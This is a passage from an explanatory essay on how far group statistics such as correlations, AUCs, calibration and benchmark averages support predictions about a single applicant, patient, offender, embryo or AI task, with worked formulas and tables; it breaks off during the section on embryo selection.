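# What correlations and AUCs can and cannot say about an individual

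## The numbers involved and the step from group to individual

Correlations and AUCs sum up in one number how well one measurement predicts another across many cases. Employers and colleges use them to judge hiring and admission tests, hospitals to judge models that estimate a patient's risk, and courts and prisons to judge tools that estimate the risk of a new offence. Developers of AI systems rely on a similar statistic, the average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. All of these numbers describe a group, but most people who use them are dealing with a single applicant, patient or task, and they need to know how much of the accuracy applies to that case.

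Suppose a company's records show a correlation of .30 between applicants' test scores and their later job performance. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, about 60% of applicants fall in the same half on both and about 40% do not, according to EJP Blog's *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?* So about 40 of every 100 applicants who score in the lower half go on to perform in the upper half. A recruiter who tells a new applicant with a lower-half score that she is unlikely to do well overstates the evidence, because her chance of performing in the upper half is only a little below even.

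A correlation of .30 is ordinary for a hiring test. The Carnegie Foundation's *Predicting Complex Performance* (2007) reports that such tests usually reach around .30 and rarely exceed .40. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives .31 for tests of general cognitive ability and .42 for structured interviews, the best single predictor in its comparison. Sackett and colleagues argue that a misapplied statistical correction inflated the .51 that an influential 1998 summary gave for cognitive ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports only .22 from data collected in this century.

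### The terms

A *case* is the one person, patient, task or run of an AI system that a claim is about. A *group-level claim* is about an average, a proportion or a ranking over many cases ("applicants with higher scores perform better on average"). An *individual-level claim* is about what one named case is, can do or will do ("she will do badly"). The *criterion* is the outcome that a test's makers want to predict, such as a supervisor's rating of 4 out of 5 after a year in the job, or a new arrest within two years of release.

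*Correlation*, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures follow a straight-line relation across cases. To compute it, express every score as its distance from the average, counted in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Call these distances $z_x$ for the test and $z_y$ for the criterion. The correlation is the average of their products over all *N* cases:

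$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum z_x z_y$$

With *r* = .30, applicants who score one standard deviation above the mean on the test perform, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above the mean at work.

Many outcomes are yes-or-no, and for these researchers usually report the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose five people leave prison with scores of 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 on a risk scale, and the two with scores of 8 and 5 reoffend. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender, and the reoffender has the higher score in all but one (5 against 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or .83. A scale no better than a coin toss would have an AUC of .5, and a perfect scale would have an AUC of 1.

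The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the outcome, here two in five, or 40%. The *threshold* is the score above which a user of the tool flags or selects a case. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. With the threshold at 4, three of the five people count as high-risk (those with 8, 6 and 5), and two of them reoffend, so the positive predictive value is 67%. With the threshold at 7, the tool flags only the person with 8, who reoffends. The positive predictive value rises to 100%, but the tool misses the other reoffender. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC, which is .83.

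*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed proportions in groups of cases. For example, among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have or develop the disease (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). A *prediction interval* is the range in which the outcome of one new case should fall with a stated probability. A company might calculate that 95% of applicants with a certain score will earn performance ratings between 42 and 78 out of 100. Even if the company knows the average rating of these applicants to within a point, the range for any one of them is still 36 points wide.

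An *uninformed baseline* shows how accurate a predictor can be without using any information specific to the case. If 10% of patients have a disease, someone who calls every patient healthy is right 90% of the time. If applicants are divided into equal thirds by job performance, a blind guess at an applicant's third is right 33.3% of the time. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, calculates that using a personality score that correlates .25 with performance raises this to 40.5%. He also notes that if "the best" means the top third, most applicants are not among the best whatever their personality score. Even among those in the top third on the personality scale, only 43.6% are. An employer could therefore truthfully tell nearly everyone that they are unlikely to be among the best, almost entirely because only a third of applicants can be.

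### Four claims that people run together

Someone who reports that a test "predicts" an outcome may mean any of the following:

1. The score is associated with the outcome.
2. The score ranks cases better than chance.
3. The score gives calibrated probabilities.
4. The score classifies a single case reliably.

Each of these needs more evidence than the one before, and a correlation or an AUC alone supports only association and ranking.

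A score and an outcome are associated if the outcome tends to differ with the score, and in a large enough sample even a tiny correlation will establish that. Mõttus takes .05 as a fair estimate of the correlation between conscientiousness and physical health. Researchers can truthfully call the two associated, but knowing which third of the population a person falls into on conscientiousness raises the accuracy of guessing their third on health only from 33.3% to 34.7%.

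Ranking also requires the relation to run in one direction. If the lowest and the highest scorers both did badly in a job, scores and performance would be associated, but sorting applicants by score would achieve little. The AUC measures ranking directly, while a correlation does so less directly. When both measures follow a bell curve, *r* = .30 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants is the better performer about 60% of the time. A company that hires hundreds of people may well want that improvement over chance.

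In criminal justice, .70 has become a customary minimum for an acceptable AUC, and *Forks Over Knives* (2020) cites a definition of "adequate" that starts there. The figure is only a convention about ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, hold that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful, because the AUC does not reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does.

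The AUC also does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the five scores from the prison example are read as probabilities of 80, 60, 50, 30 and 20%, they imply 2.4 reoffenders, fairly close to the actual 2. If each probability is divided by 100, they imply that practically nobody will reoffend, but the AUC is still .83. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues make the same point with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. After such a division, doctors following the model would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery, and the AUC would not change. Correlations have the same defect, since multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not change *r*.

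This also happens, less severely, with models in use. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, with AUCs of .771 and .776. The model with the slightly higher AUC overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would select 110.

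To show calibration, researchers have to compare the predicted probabilities with what happened to new cases, preferably where the model will be used, since disease rates differ between hospitals and change over time. This takes a fair amount of data. One suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. Many researchers don't check calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of discrimination (how well a model ranks) and only 36% with a measure of calibration.

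Even perfect calibration does not amount to reliable classification. Suppose a calibrated tool assigns a risk of 40% to a thousand people. About 400 of them will have the outcome, exactly as promised, and the tool gives no hint as to which 400. A perfectly calibrated tool could even assign the base rate to everybody. To sort single cases reliably, the probabilities have to lie close to 0 or 1 as well as being right. (Strictly speaking, a badly calibrated score could also classify well, if people with and without the outcome never had overlapping scores. With the tests and tools at issue here they overlap a great deal.)

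The evidence for a claim of this kind is the record of errors at the threshold in use, which an AUC does not contain. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review of models that predict lung complications around surgery, notes that the AUC gives neither the positive predictive value nor a model's performance at a clinically relevant threshold. For correlations, Kennaway (1998) calculates in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* that a correlation of about .99 is needed just to tell whether a person is above or below average on the criterion and be right 95% of the time across the whole population.

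The recruiter's remark that the applicant is "unlikely to do well" is a claim about probability, so it needs evidence of calibration, and the applicant will probably hear it as a classification. The company's evidence is a correlation of .30, which does not establish calibration.

### Two senses of "capability"

A correlation or an AUC measures a predictor's capability, in the sense of its ability to tell individuals apart. "Capability" can also mean the ability of the person or AI system taking the test to perform a given task, such as welding a seam or finding the fault in a program.

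A test's ability to tell applicants apart is separate from the applicants' ability to do the job. If a hundred applicants can all do the job about equally well, the test will barely correlate with their performance, because there is almost no difference in performance to predict. In a different pool, the test might rank a hundred people accurately even though none of them can do the job. So neither a low correlation nor a high one shows what anyone in the pool is able to do.

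Philosophers have long asked what it means for a person or a machine to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on this work to propose that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put the verb in quotation marks to avoid assuming that a model is an agent. They also distinguish generic from specific capabilities: "Jian can hit a home run" is generic, and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is specific. Their account deals with the generic kind. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is exercising it successfully.

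*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) turns the generic notion into a formula. A model $\mathcal{M}$ has a capability if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{M}}}\left[m(\mathcal{M}; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

Here *q* is a query drawn from a population of queries *Q*, *p* is a prompt (the wording that presents the query to the model) drawn from a population of prompts, *m* scores the model's answer, and 𝔼 is the average over all those draws. The average must stay significantly above a baseline τ, even when the wording changes slightly. Under this definition, a capability is a group-level claim in which the group consists of questions rather than people. A model can therefore meet the definition by a wide margin and still fail on a particular user's question.

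Both senses therefore involve an inference from many cases to one. We use a predictor's accuracy over many people to judge one person, and a test-taker's success over many tasks to infer success on one task.

### Where the step occurs

According to Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017), academics sometimes call applying group data to a single person the "group-to-individual" or "G2i" problem. In psychological testing, assessors take this step whenever they give an applicant or client feedback that uses a correlation to make a forecast about that person.

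The best-known example in risk assessment comes from a sentencing hearing in Wisconsin, where the judge told Eric Loomis that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, though it cautioned that such scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, FindLaw copy).

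AI developers and customers move from group to individual when they treat a benchmark average as a forecast for the next task they give the system. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses the example of a score of 85% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. That score provides some information about overall performance but little about how the system will do on future questions, especially ones that differ from those in the test.

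## How far a correlation narrows the guess about one person

Two short formulas turn a correlation into a forecast for one person. One gives the best guess, and the other gives the likely size of the error. Put the test and the outcome in standard scores again, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The straight line that fits the data best then has a slope equal to the correlation, and the prediction for someone with a test score of $z_x$ is

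$$\hat{z}_y = r z_x$$

With *r* = .30, an applicant who scores two standard deviations above the mean has a predicted outcome 0.60 standard deviations above the mean. Unless the correlation is perfect, the prediction is closer to the average than the score is, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

The person's actual result is the prediction plus an error: $z_y = r z_x + e$. Because the line is the best-fitting one, the errors do not correlate with the predictions, and the variances (squared standard deviations) of the two parts add up to the variance of the outcome, which is 1. The predictions have a variance of $r^2$. That leaves $1 - r^2$ for the errors, so their standard deviation is

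$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Multiplying the outcome's standard deviation by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, gives the *standard error of estimate*, which is roughly the size of a typical miss. Lane's *Standard Error of the Estimate* gives an example with five pairs of numbers and a correlation of .63. The outcome's standard deviation is 0.96 and the standard error of estimate is 0.75, so even this fairly strong correlation removes only about a fifth of the spread.

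The reduction is much smaller at the correlations typical in hiring and psychology. *On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (Piaget-Rossel and Rousson, 2024) expresses the reduction as the percentage by which knowing a person's score narrows the prediction interval for that person.

| *r* | *r*² | Remaining spread (in standard deviations) | Interval narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | .04 | .98 | 2% |
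| .30 | .09 | .95 | 5% |
| .50 | .25 | .87 | 13% |
| .866 | .75 | .50 | 50% |

Even the .42 of structured interviews narrows the interval by only 9%.

Researchers more often report *r*², the "share of variance explained", which makes a correlation look stronger (25% instead of 13% at *r* = .50). Both figures are correct, but variance is measured in squared units. Piaget-Rossel and Rousson compare using *r*² to calculating in squared dollars what share of a budget goes on rent.

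Psychologists have known this for a century. In 1919 Kelley called $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ the "coefficient of alienation", and Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in employment psychology*, pointed out that the error at a correlation of .30 is nearly as large as at .10. Brogden objected in 1946 that such figures concern error rather than the main purpose of prediction. His objection holds for an employer who hires hundreds of people, since small average gains add up, but it does not help anyone who has to judge a single applicant.

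### A worked case

An applicant scores one standard deviation above the mean on a test that correlates with performance at *r* = .30. If performance scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, her predicted performance is 100 + .30 × 15 = 104.5. The standard error of estimate is 15 × √(1 − .30²), or 14.3 points. In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so her 95% prediction interval is 104.5 ± 28, or about 76 to 133.

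Without the test score, the interval would have been about 71 to 129. The score moves the middle of the interval up by 4.5 points and narrows its width from 59 points to about 56. Her chance of performing above average rises from 50% to 62%, and her chance of reaching 115 or more rises from 16% to 23%.

The calculation assumes a straight-line relation and errors that follow a bell curve with the same spread at every score. If performance varies more among high scorers than among low scorers, a high scorer's interval should be wider than the calculated one.

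It also assumes that the employer knows the correlation exactly. In practice researchers estimate it from a sample, and Piaget-Rossel and Rousson give a wider interval that allows for this. If the figures above came from a study of 20 people, the margin of 28 points would grow to about 32. With 500 people it would grow by only about a tenth of a point. A larger study would bring the margin closer to 28, but not below it.

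A large study precisely estimates the *average* performance of people with her score, but that precision is easy to mistake for an ability to predict individuals. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports randomized experiments in which even experts confused the two.

Adding more tests narrows the interval less than one might hope. With several tests the formula stays the same, except that *r* becomes the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted combination of the tests. If the tests do not correlate with each other, their *r*² values add up. Halving the interval takes an *r*² of .75, so an employer would need nine uncorrelated tests that each correlate .30 with the outcome. Real tests usually do correlate with each other. Kennaway doubts that anyone has ever explained nearly all the variation in an outcome by combining many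 small correlations, and asks to hear of any real study that has.

Correcting the correlation for measurement error in the test doesn't help much either. The correction estimates how strong the relation would be if the test were perfect, but the recruiter has only the imperfect score. Mõttus does see a case for correcting for error in the *outcome*, because an employer wants to predict how well someone really works, rather than how a supervisor rates them.

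### Which of two people will do better

An employer with two applicants for one job may not care about their exact ratings, only about who will do better. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, proposed expressing a correlation as the chance that the person with the higher score, out of two picked at random, is also higher on the outcome:

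$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

This formula gives the 60% for *r* = .30, and it gives 67% for *r* = .50. Wuensch's (2015) teaching note *CL* illustrates it with Karl Pearson's 1896 data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at .40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

The formula holds when the two measures are *jointly normal*, meaning that their scatterplot is an elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle. Then the difference between two people's test scores correlates at *r* with the difference between their outcomes. As before, the outcome difference can be split into a part that follows from the test and an error. Plotted against each other in standard units, the test difference and the error form a round cloud, in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. The test difference and the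 outcome difference have the same sign in (90° + arcsin *r*) out of every 180° of directions. At *r* = .50 the arcsine is 30°, so the higher scorer does better in 120/180, or two-thirds, of pairs.

The same geometry applies to one person's distance from the two averages, so the share of applicants who fall in the same half on both measures at *r* = .30 is also 60%. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) point out this equality in *Common language effect size for correlations*.

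The formula can be quite inaccurate if the two variables aren't jointly normal. For example, if a few extreme cases produce most of a correlation, the higher scorer in an ordinary pair may do better only slightly more than half the time. The 60% is also an average over all pairs, from near-ties to wide gaps. If one applicant scores a standard deviation above the mean and the other a standard deviation below it, the chance that the higher scorer does better rises to 67%.

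### Low, middle and high scorers

Most people find it easier to think of someone as low, medium or high in a trait than as 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. Mõttus therefore divides the scatterplot into a three-by-three grid, with a third of people counted as low, a third as medium and a third as high on each measure. For each correlation, he simulates a large population, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and calculates what share of each group on one measure falls into each group on the other. With no correlation, the share in every column of this table would be 33.3%, which is also how often a blind guess would be right in every column except "High, then low".

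| *r* | Example | High, then high | High, then low | Medium, then medium | Same third overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | Conscientiousness and physical health | 35.3% | 31.4% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| .25 | Conscientiousness and job performance | 43.6% | 23.6% | 34.3% | 40.5% |
| .50 | Self-rating and a rating by someone who knows the person well | 54.9% | 14.0% | 37.8% | 49.2% |
| .70 | Two questionnaires on neuroticism (proneness to negative emotions) | 65.6% | 6.6% | 44.2% | 58.4% |

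At ordinary correlations, a medium score carries almost no information. Someone in the middle third on conscientiousness has a 34.3% chance of being a medium performer and a 32.9% chance each of being a low or a high one. This follows from the formulas above, because a medium scorer's $z_x$ is close to 0. The prediction is therefore also close to 0, the same guess one would make without the test, and the remaining spread is nearly as wide as before. Mõttus adds that medium scorers can end up either higher or lower, while high scorers can only move down. Even at *r* = .70, someone who gets a medium result for neuroticism and takes another questionnaire will get a different result more often than not.

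In *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, Gardner and Neufeld (2013) divide both measures into tenths. At *r* = .50, only 32% of people in the top tenth on one measure are in the top tenth on the other, and on average only 17% of people are in the same tenth on both. Even at *r* = .90, the average is 36%. They conclude that higher correlations add relatively little to predictions about individuals.

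Near the middle of an IQ scale, a tenth of the population spans less than 4 points, so a forecast that is 5 points off counts as a failure. Some of Gardner and Neufeld's percentages also look different when compared with blind guessing. Applying *r* = .50 to IQ and school grades, they report that a student in the second-highest tenth for IQ will do that well or better in grades only 36% of the time. With no correlation the chance would be 20%, so the IQ score nearly doubles it. For a student of average IQ they report 58%, but that counts six of the ten groups as a success, so a blind guess would be right 60% of the time.

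Their simulation also shows that an extreme score supports a rough guess about a person much better than a precise one. They drew 1,000 cases from a population in which two measures correlated at .50. Of the 100 people with the highest scores on one measure, only 36 were in the top tenth on the other, but 85 were in the upper half.

### Does it take a correlation of .99?

Kennaway claims that even telling whether someone is above or below average takes a correlation of about .99. This claim rests on the same formula as the comparison of two people. The best guess is that anyone above average on the test is also above average on the outcome. This guess is right for 67% of people at *r* = .50 and for 80% at *r* = .80. Being right 95% of the time requires an *r* of .988, and being right 99% of the time requires .9995.

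The arithmetic is correct, but the correlation required depends on the 95% standard, which Kennaway borrows from the detection of statistical trends. A correlation of .95 is enough to be right 90% of the time, and .81 is enough for 80%. The standard is also an average over everybody, including people so close to the middle that it hardly matters which side they are on.

With extreme scorers one can be more confident. Kennaway calculates how many people have a score so far from the mean that the guess about them has at least a 95% chance of being right. The same calculation works for an 80% standard and for *r* = .30, which he does not tabulate:

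| *r* | Right on average | People classifiable with 95% confidence | People classifiable with 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 60% | 1 in 6 million | 0.7% |
| .50 | 67% | 0.4% | 14% |
| .80 | 80% | 22% | 53% |
| .90 | 86% | 43% | 68% |
| .99 | 95% | 82% | 90% |

A correlation of .80 therefore supports a confident statement about roughly one person in five by the strict standard and about half by the looser one. Such a test can be useful for individuals, provided its users say nothing about the rest. But at *r* = .30, relaxing the standard hardly helps, since even at 80% more than 99 people in 100 cannot be classified. So .99 is too strict as a general minimum, but Kennaway is right about hiring tests and most of the correlations psychologists publish.

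### Saying it correctly

According to Macmillan's *The Meaning of Correlation*, a textbook page, a positive correlation means that a person who scores high on one measure "is likely to have a high score on the other". Whether this is true depends on what counts as high. If high means the upper half, it is true for any positive correlation, though at *r* = .30 only 60% of people in the upper half on one measure are also in the upper half on the other. If high means the top third, the correlation has to be above .40, according to Mõttus. If it means the top tenth, Gardner and Neufeld's figures put the minimum between .70 and .90.

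Correlations in psychology are most often between .15 and .25. In that range, about 60% of people in the top third on one measure are outside the top third on the other, so the textbook's sentence is usually false unless "high" means above average. It would be true if "likely" meant "more likely than other people", but few readers will take it that way.

Leaving people out can produce a more impressive number. The EJP Blog calculates that at *r* = .30, 45.7% of people in the top third on conscientiousness are also in the top third on job performance. Dropping everyone with a medium value on either measure raises the figure to 67.8%, but it excludes more than half of the people.

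It is also easy to apply a figure for a whole range of scores to one person. The ACT, an American college admission test, correlates at .767 with the US military's aptitude test. A potential recruit who scores exactly 22 on the ACT, slightly above the national average, has about a 61% chance of ranking in the upper half on the military test. Liu and colleagues report this chance as 83%, but their formula covers everyone who scores above 22, including the best students in the country.

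Mõttus suggests either describing only groups (people with higher scores tend to perform better) or giving the probability as a number. Readers also need the baseline to interpret that number. At *r* = .30, an employer could truthfully write, "Of every 100 applicants in the top third on this test, about 46 will be in the top third for performance, compared with 33 of every 100 applicants overall." These figures describe differences between people, so they don't show how an applicant's own work would change if she became more conscientious. Showing that would take data on the same person over time.

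The recruiter can do the same by telling the applicant who scored in the lower half that she has about a 40 in 100 chance of performing in the upper half. If he knows she scored exactly one standard deviation below the mean, her chance is 38 in 100.

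## What the same correlation is worth when many are selected

A company that fills 200 places from 1,000 applicants gains if the people it takes do better on average than those it would have taken without the test, even if it is wrong about some of them. A correlation of .30 can be quite useful for that.

Squaring a correlation tends to hide its value when many people are selected. In 1994 the president of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote to *Newsweek* that the prediction from employment tests was not strong, only "about nine percent of the variation in job performance", which is .30 squared. Lubinski and Humphreys (1997), in *Incorporating General Intelligence Into Epidemiology and the Social Sciences*, reply that this figure is irrelevant in many situations. In their example, 30% of all applicants would succeed in a training programme, and a test correlates .30 with success. If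 the company admits the top 20% of scorers, 46% of its trainees will succeed.

The 46% comes from tables that Taylor and Russell published in 1939. To use them, one needs the correlation, the base rate of success and the *selection ratio*, which is the share of applicants the company takes. With 1,000 applicants and 200 places, the example works out as follows:

| How the company fills 200 places | Trainees who succeed | Trainees who fail | Rejected applicants who would have succeeded |
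|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 60 | 140 | 240 |
| Test with *r* = .30 | 92 | 108 | 208 |
| Perfect test | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The company would have to train about 307 people chosen by lottery to get 92 who succeed, so using the test can save a lot of money if training is expensive. But most of the people the company admits with the test still fail, and it turns away 208 who would have succeeded.

The benefit also depends on how selective the company can be. If it had to fill 800 places from the same 1,000 applicants, the success rate would rise only from 30% to 33%.

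### Why the gain follows *r* and not *r*²

Averaging the forecast for one applicant, *r* times her test score, over everyone the company hires gives

$$\text{average gain in performance} = r \times \text{average test score of those hired}$$

The top fifth of applicants score an average of 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the test. With *r* = .30, their performance will average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is proportional to *r*, so this test gives 30% of the gain from a perfect test, although it explains only 9% of the variance in performance.

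Experimental psychologists routinely report the difference between two groups in standard deviations, as Lubinski and Humphreys point out. They commonly call a treatment effect large if the treated and untreated groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a correlation of only .37, or 14% of the variance.

The gain is also fairly dependable when the company hires many people, because individual errors partly cancel out. In the earlier example (mean 100, standard deviation 15), the typical error for one person was 14.3 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the average of *n* people is 14.3/√*n*, or 1.4 points for 100 people. A company that hires 100 people from the top fifth can expect their average performance to be 106.3, give or take 2.8 points, compared with a margin of 28 points for any one of them.

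Lubinski and Humphreys used data on about 95,000 American students in their last year of high school to show how much averaging can raise a correlation. Among individual students, intelligence correlated about .42 with the family's social and economic status. The researchers then sorted the students into 20 narrow bands by intelligence, and the average intelligence of the bands correlated above .99 with their average status. A policymaker can use the second figure to understand how groups differ, but applying it to an individual student would be a serious mistake.

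### The binomial effect size display

In *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, Rosenthal and Rubin (1982) proposed the *binomial effect size display* to show lay readers the practical importance of a correlation. It turns *r* into two success rates, 50% plus half of *r* and 50% minus half of *r*. A correlation of .30 between a treatment and recovery becomes 65% recovery with the treatment and 35% without it, which sounds much more impressive than saying the treatment explains 9% of the variance.

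The derivation is in Randolph and Edmondson (2005), *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*. Draw a table with two rows (treated and untreated) and two columns (recovered and not recovered), and make every row and column add up to 100. If *a* treated patients recover, 100 − *a* do not, and the numbers for untreated patients are the reverse. The correlation between the two yes-or-no variables then simplifies to

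$$r = \frac{a}{50} - 1$$

so *a* = 50 + 50*r*, which is 65 when *r* = .30.

The 65% therefore assumes that both variables are yes-or-no, that half of the people receive the treatment, and that half of all the people, treated or not, recover. These assumptions don't fit hiring tests, because test scores and job performance both vary by degrees. According to the EJP Blog, splitting both at the median reduces a correlation of .30 to just under .20, so only 60% of applicants fall in the same half on both. An applicant who scores in the upper half therefore has a 60% chance of performing in the upper half, and the formula that gives 65% is the wrong one to use.

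The display can be far off for rare outcomes if one takes it literally. Lubinski and Humphreys put the correlation between smoking in pregnancy and low birth weight at about .10 when both are recorded as yes or no. The display converts this to underweight babies for 55% of smokers and 45% of non-smokers. In the American birth statistics reproduced in the same paper, between 5% and about 13% of babies in every ethnic group are underweight.

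It is easy to slip into this literal reading. Randolph and Edmondson describe an audience that could not interpret a correlation of .065 between an after-school programme and achievement, but understood it at once when it was displayed as percentages. They warn that readers may mistake such percentages for raw data, but they themselves say that about 53% of students in the programme improved, which nobody had measured.

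Thompson and Schumacker (1997) conclude in *An Evaluation of Rosenthal and Rubin's Binomial Effect Size Display* that the display suits only two-by-two tables and adds little to the raw percentages there. Rosenthal conceded that the difference in raw proportions or the relative risk is better when one outcome is much more common than the other. The display is most defensible when a summary of many studies reports only *r* and the raw percentages are unavailable, provided the reader is told that the 50% base rate is invented.

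### Corrected correlations

Many published correlations for hiring tests are higher than the ones researchers observed. In the influential 1998 summary, the observed correlation for structured interviews was .28. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to .37, and correcting for restricted range raised it to .51.

The first correction is needed because two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. Psychologists estimate the *reliability* of the ratings, $r_{yy}$, from the correlation between the two supervisors' ratings, and divide:

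$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{yy}}}$$

With a reliability of .60, an observed correlation of .31 becomes .31/.775 = .40.

Restricted range is a problem because a company can compare test scores with performance only for people who work there. If it hired them by their scores, the low scorers are missing and the correlation among the rest is lower than it would be among all applicants. Let *U* be the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by that among employees. Then

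$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

If the company hired the top half of scorers, the standard deviation of employees' scores is .60 times that of applicants' scores, so *U* is 1.67 and an observed correlation of .30 becomes .46.

Both corrections have a legitimate purpose, but neither reduces the error for a particular applicant. The first estimates how closely the test relates to performance itself rather than to one supervisor's opinion of it. The second estimates the relation in the whole applicant pool.

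The formula that corrects a correlation for restricted range assumes that the line relating scores to performance, and the scatter around it, are the same for applicants and employees. Suppose the employees' performance has a standard deviation of 15, so that the typical error at *r* = .30 is 14.3 points. Among all applicants, performance would vary more, with a standard deviation of about 16.2, and the correlation would be .46, but the typical error would still be 14.3 points. The correlation is higher only because applicants differ more from each other than employees do.

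Correcting for unreliable ratings reduces the calculated error, but only for predicting an ideal measure of performance that the company doesn't have. To forecast the rating a supervisor will actually give, the recruiter has to use the observed correlation of .31. Even a correlation of .40 would leave 92% of the original spread, instead of 95%.

The Carnegie Foundation essay raises the correlation from .30 to about .50 partly by also correcting for unreliability in the test. As explained earlier, that correction doesn't help a recruiter.

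### The dispute over the size of the corrections

The lower recent estimates come largely from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They accept the formula for restricted range but object to the values of *U* that researchers have used in it.

In a *predictive* study, applicants take the test and researchers later look at how those hired perform. In a *concurrent* study, people who already work at the company take it. Usually only predictive studies record the spread of scores among applicants, so analysts took *U* from them and applied it to all studies. But Sackett and colleagues argue that in most concurrent studies, the company had hired its employees by some other method, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview ratings and test scores correlate.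 Even if they correlate at .50, test scores keep at least 90% of their spread unless the company hires fewer than about one applicant in ten.

The table compares the 1998 estimates with the revised ones and adds the average gain from hiring the top fifth of applicants (the revised correlation times 1.40). Some changes come from newer data rather than the corrections.

| Method | 1998 | Revised | Average gain (in standard deviations) |
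|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 0.59 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 0.56 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 0.46 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | 0.43 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | 0.43 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | .31 | .19 | 0.27 |
| Work experience | .18 | .07 | 0.10 |

Critics object most to the figure for cognitive ability. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a 2023 commentary, cites evidence that the spread of ability scores among employees is typically about .70 of that among applicants, compared with about .90 for personality scores. If .70 applied to all the ability studies, the formula above would raise .31 to .42. Other critics add that most of these studies used a US Employment Service test battery whose manual lists the spread of scores in every sample, so the spread did not have to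 be guessed. Cucina and Hayes (2023) argue that a lower figure for ability leads to several paradoxes.

Sackett and colleagues tested how much their decision not to correct could matter. When they assumed that an earlier hiring method correlated .50 with the test and admitted only one applicant in twenty, their estimates rose by .02 on average and by .04 at most. This answers the objection only if companies had rarely hired people on a similar test before, and the critics' data on ability tests suggest that the range of scores was narrower than they assumed. The true figure for the older studies may well be between .31 and .42.

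The difference between a correlation of .31 and one of .42 matters to a large employer, since hiring the top fifth would yield an average gain of 0.43 standard deviations at .31 and 0.59 at .42. It matters little to a single applicant, whose prediction interval would be nearly as wide at .42 as at .31.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who choose among embryos pick the best of a group, as an employer does, but usually only once and for one child, so their position is between the employer's and the applicant's. Companies such as Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus analyse the DNA of embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and calculate *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a disease or a trait such as intelligence.

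If the parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over a random pick is

$$\text{expected gain} = r \times s \times m_n$$

Here *r* is the correlation between score and outcome among siblings, and *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome among siblings. The highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve is, on average, $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean. $m_n$ is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, so each additional embryo adds less than the one before.

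The correlation has to come from siblings because a correlation among unrelated people includes influences that cannot help parents choose between embryos. A child with a high score for educational success usually has parents with high scores, who may also have provided a home with more books. Scores can also reflect differences in ancestry that accompany differences in living conditions. Embryos of the same couple have the same ancestors and would grow up in the same home, and they differ only in which half of each parent's genes they inherited.

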